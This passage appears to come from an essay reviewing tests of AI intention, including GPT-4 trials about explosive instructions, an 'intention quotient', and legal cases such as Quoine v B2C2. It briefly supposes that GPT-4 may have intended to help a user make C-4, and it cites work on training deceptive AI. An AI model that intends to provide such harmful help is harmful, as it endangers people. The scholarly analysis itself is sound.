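Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. In that case the test was wrong, because the observers had misunderstood how GPT-4 represented the situation. Or the name may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case it may have intended to teach the user after all. A further trial could have mentioned C-4 without saying that the user already knew how to make it, which could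 have helped separate the effect of the name from that of the user's knowledge.

Later work has included such a control, though not to test intention. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) tests whether an agent's final action changes when the decisive reason changes, but not when only an irrelevant cue changes. Structured agents did better than a highly random control on all seven datasets.

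Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, develops a graded measure that was first published in 2023. It compares how likely an agent's behaviour makes an outcome with the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable behaviour could have produced:

intention quotient = (actual probability − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. A car trying to hit the pedestrian could have raised the probability of a collision to 0.9, a car trying to avoid it could have lowered it to 0.1, and this car's behaviour made it 0.3. The quotient is (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25, which is weak evidence of intention. If the highest and lowest probabilities are close together, the car had little influence on the outcome, and the method is to examine how it would have behaved in similar situations. The quotient works for long shots, since a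 marksman who takes the best shot available scores 1 no matter how unlikely he is to hit. But the aircraft bomber may also score close to 1 for killing the crew, so the quotient does not separate aims from side effects.

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence. They have not yet tried this on a real system. The average score would indicate how much supervision a system needs, but not whether it intended a particular result. Louis's average, for example, would show that he plans carefully, but not whether he meant to kill Sibella.

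Some programs learn by trial and error and never predict what their actions will do. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that these programs can still have intentions, because people also act intentionally out of habit, without stopping to plan. The argument is reasonable for an experienced driver who brakes at a red light, but that driver could say what braking does. Such a program has no causal model of its own, so applying Ward and colleagues' main definition would require an observer to supply one.

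### Mistaking carelessness for intention

A lawyer might object that tests of this kind confuse negligence with intention. A similar objection applies to one clause of Ashton's definition of direct intention. It counts a result as the agent's aim if the agent thought another available act was less likely to cause it. Ashton argues that courts reason this way when they infer an aim from someone's choice to fire a loaded gun at another person's head. But people who drive to work know that staying at home is less likely to cause a crash, and they don't aim to crash, so the clause describes recklessness at most. Ashton concedes that a self-driving car that followed the rule too strictly might never leave the garage.

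*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) goes further and suggests applying the civil standard of negligence, so that an AI system counts as intending a result if its designer could reasonably have foreseen it. That may be a sensible basis for regulating a product, but calling it negligence would be clearer. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes treating a system's pursuit of a goal as a stand-in for mens rea, and notes that courts often infer intention from the natural and probable consequences of a person's actions. That inference is acceptable as evidence, but not as a fixed rule, which Parliament abolished after *DPP v Smith*.

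The intention quotient has the same weakness. A driver drunk enough to steer almost straight at a pedestrian could score nearly as high as a murderer.

Ward and colleagues' formal definition distinguishes intending an outcome from risking it. The ship's engineer, for example, skips the $20 valve check and so risks an oil spill. To apply the definition, we suppose that oil would spill in exactly the same situations even if she made the check. The check would then cost $20 and prevent nothing, so she would have even less reason to make it. Because holding the spill fixed does not make checking the valve as good a choice as skipping the check, she did not intend the spill under this definition.

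The confusion can arise when an observer announces the outcome instead of holding it fixed in this way. If someone tells the engineer that oil is already pouring into the harbour, she will stop what she is doing and try to contain it. Her conduct changes, but only because she now has something else to do. The trials on GPT-4 also involved announcing outcomes, so they could not rule out this explanation.

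### Whose knowledge counts

When a program makes a contract, a court may have to decide whose beliefs to examine. Ashton describes *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program. Its programmer had included a very high "deep price" for it to offer if it had no market data, so that the program could operate safely in an empty market.

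About nine months later, a fault cut Quoine's own software off from its market data. The only offers available to it were B2C2's, so it treated the deep price as the market price. At that price, some of Quoine's customers appeared unable to cover their borrowing, and the software closed their positions by trading with B2C2 at about 250 times the normal rate. Quoine then cancelled the trades.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake. A contract can be void if one party is mistaken about a term and the other knows it, but no person on either side was thinking about these trades when they happened. The court reasoned that the programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always led to the same output, so it should look at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote B2C2's program. It asked whether he knew that anyone who accepted the deep price would be doing so by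 mistake and had designed the program to profit from this, not whether he could have foreseen Quoine's fault. Quoine could not prove that he had this knowledge and intent, so the contracts stood.

This is a subjective test, applied to a person's beliefs nine months before the event. It works here because the programmer had chosen the price himself. If a program had learned to offer such a price by trial and error, no programmer might ever have considered it. Ashton cites the legal scholar Yeo's suggestion that courts could then adapt the law of agency, treating the programmer as the program's employer.

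Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would instead trace the human decisions behind the program. Someone chose its objective, its training data and the setting it runs in, and someone should have been watching for harm afterwards. Hilbert would divide liability among these people according to how specific their intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also locates intention in the design, and its test is whether causing an outcome was the reason for building the program as it is.

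Hilbert accepts that hardly anyone in the chain intends the harmful result. Choosing an objective is deliberate, as driving a car is, but neither shows an intention to hurt anyone. Hilbert's approach is therefore better suited to negligence claims than to crimes that require purpose.

Criminal law can already punish an owner who deliberately uses a program to commit a crime, because the program is then only a tool. It is harder to punish an owner who only suspects that the program will do something criminal and lets it run. He cannot be an accomplice, because in law a program cannot commit a crime for him to assist. Ashton thinks a finding about what the program intended could still be evidence against him. If a simple test would have shown that the program intended fraud, an owner who deliberately avoided the test would find it harder to claim that he did not know.
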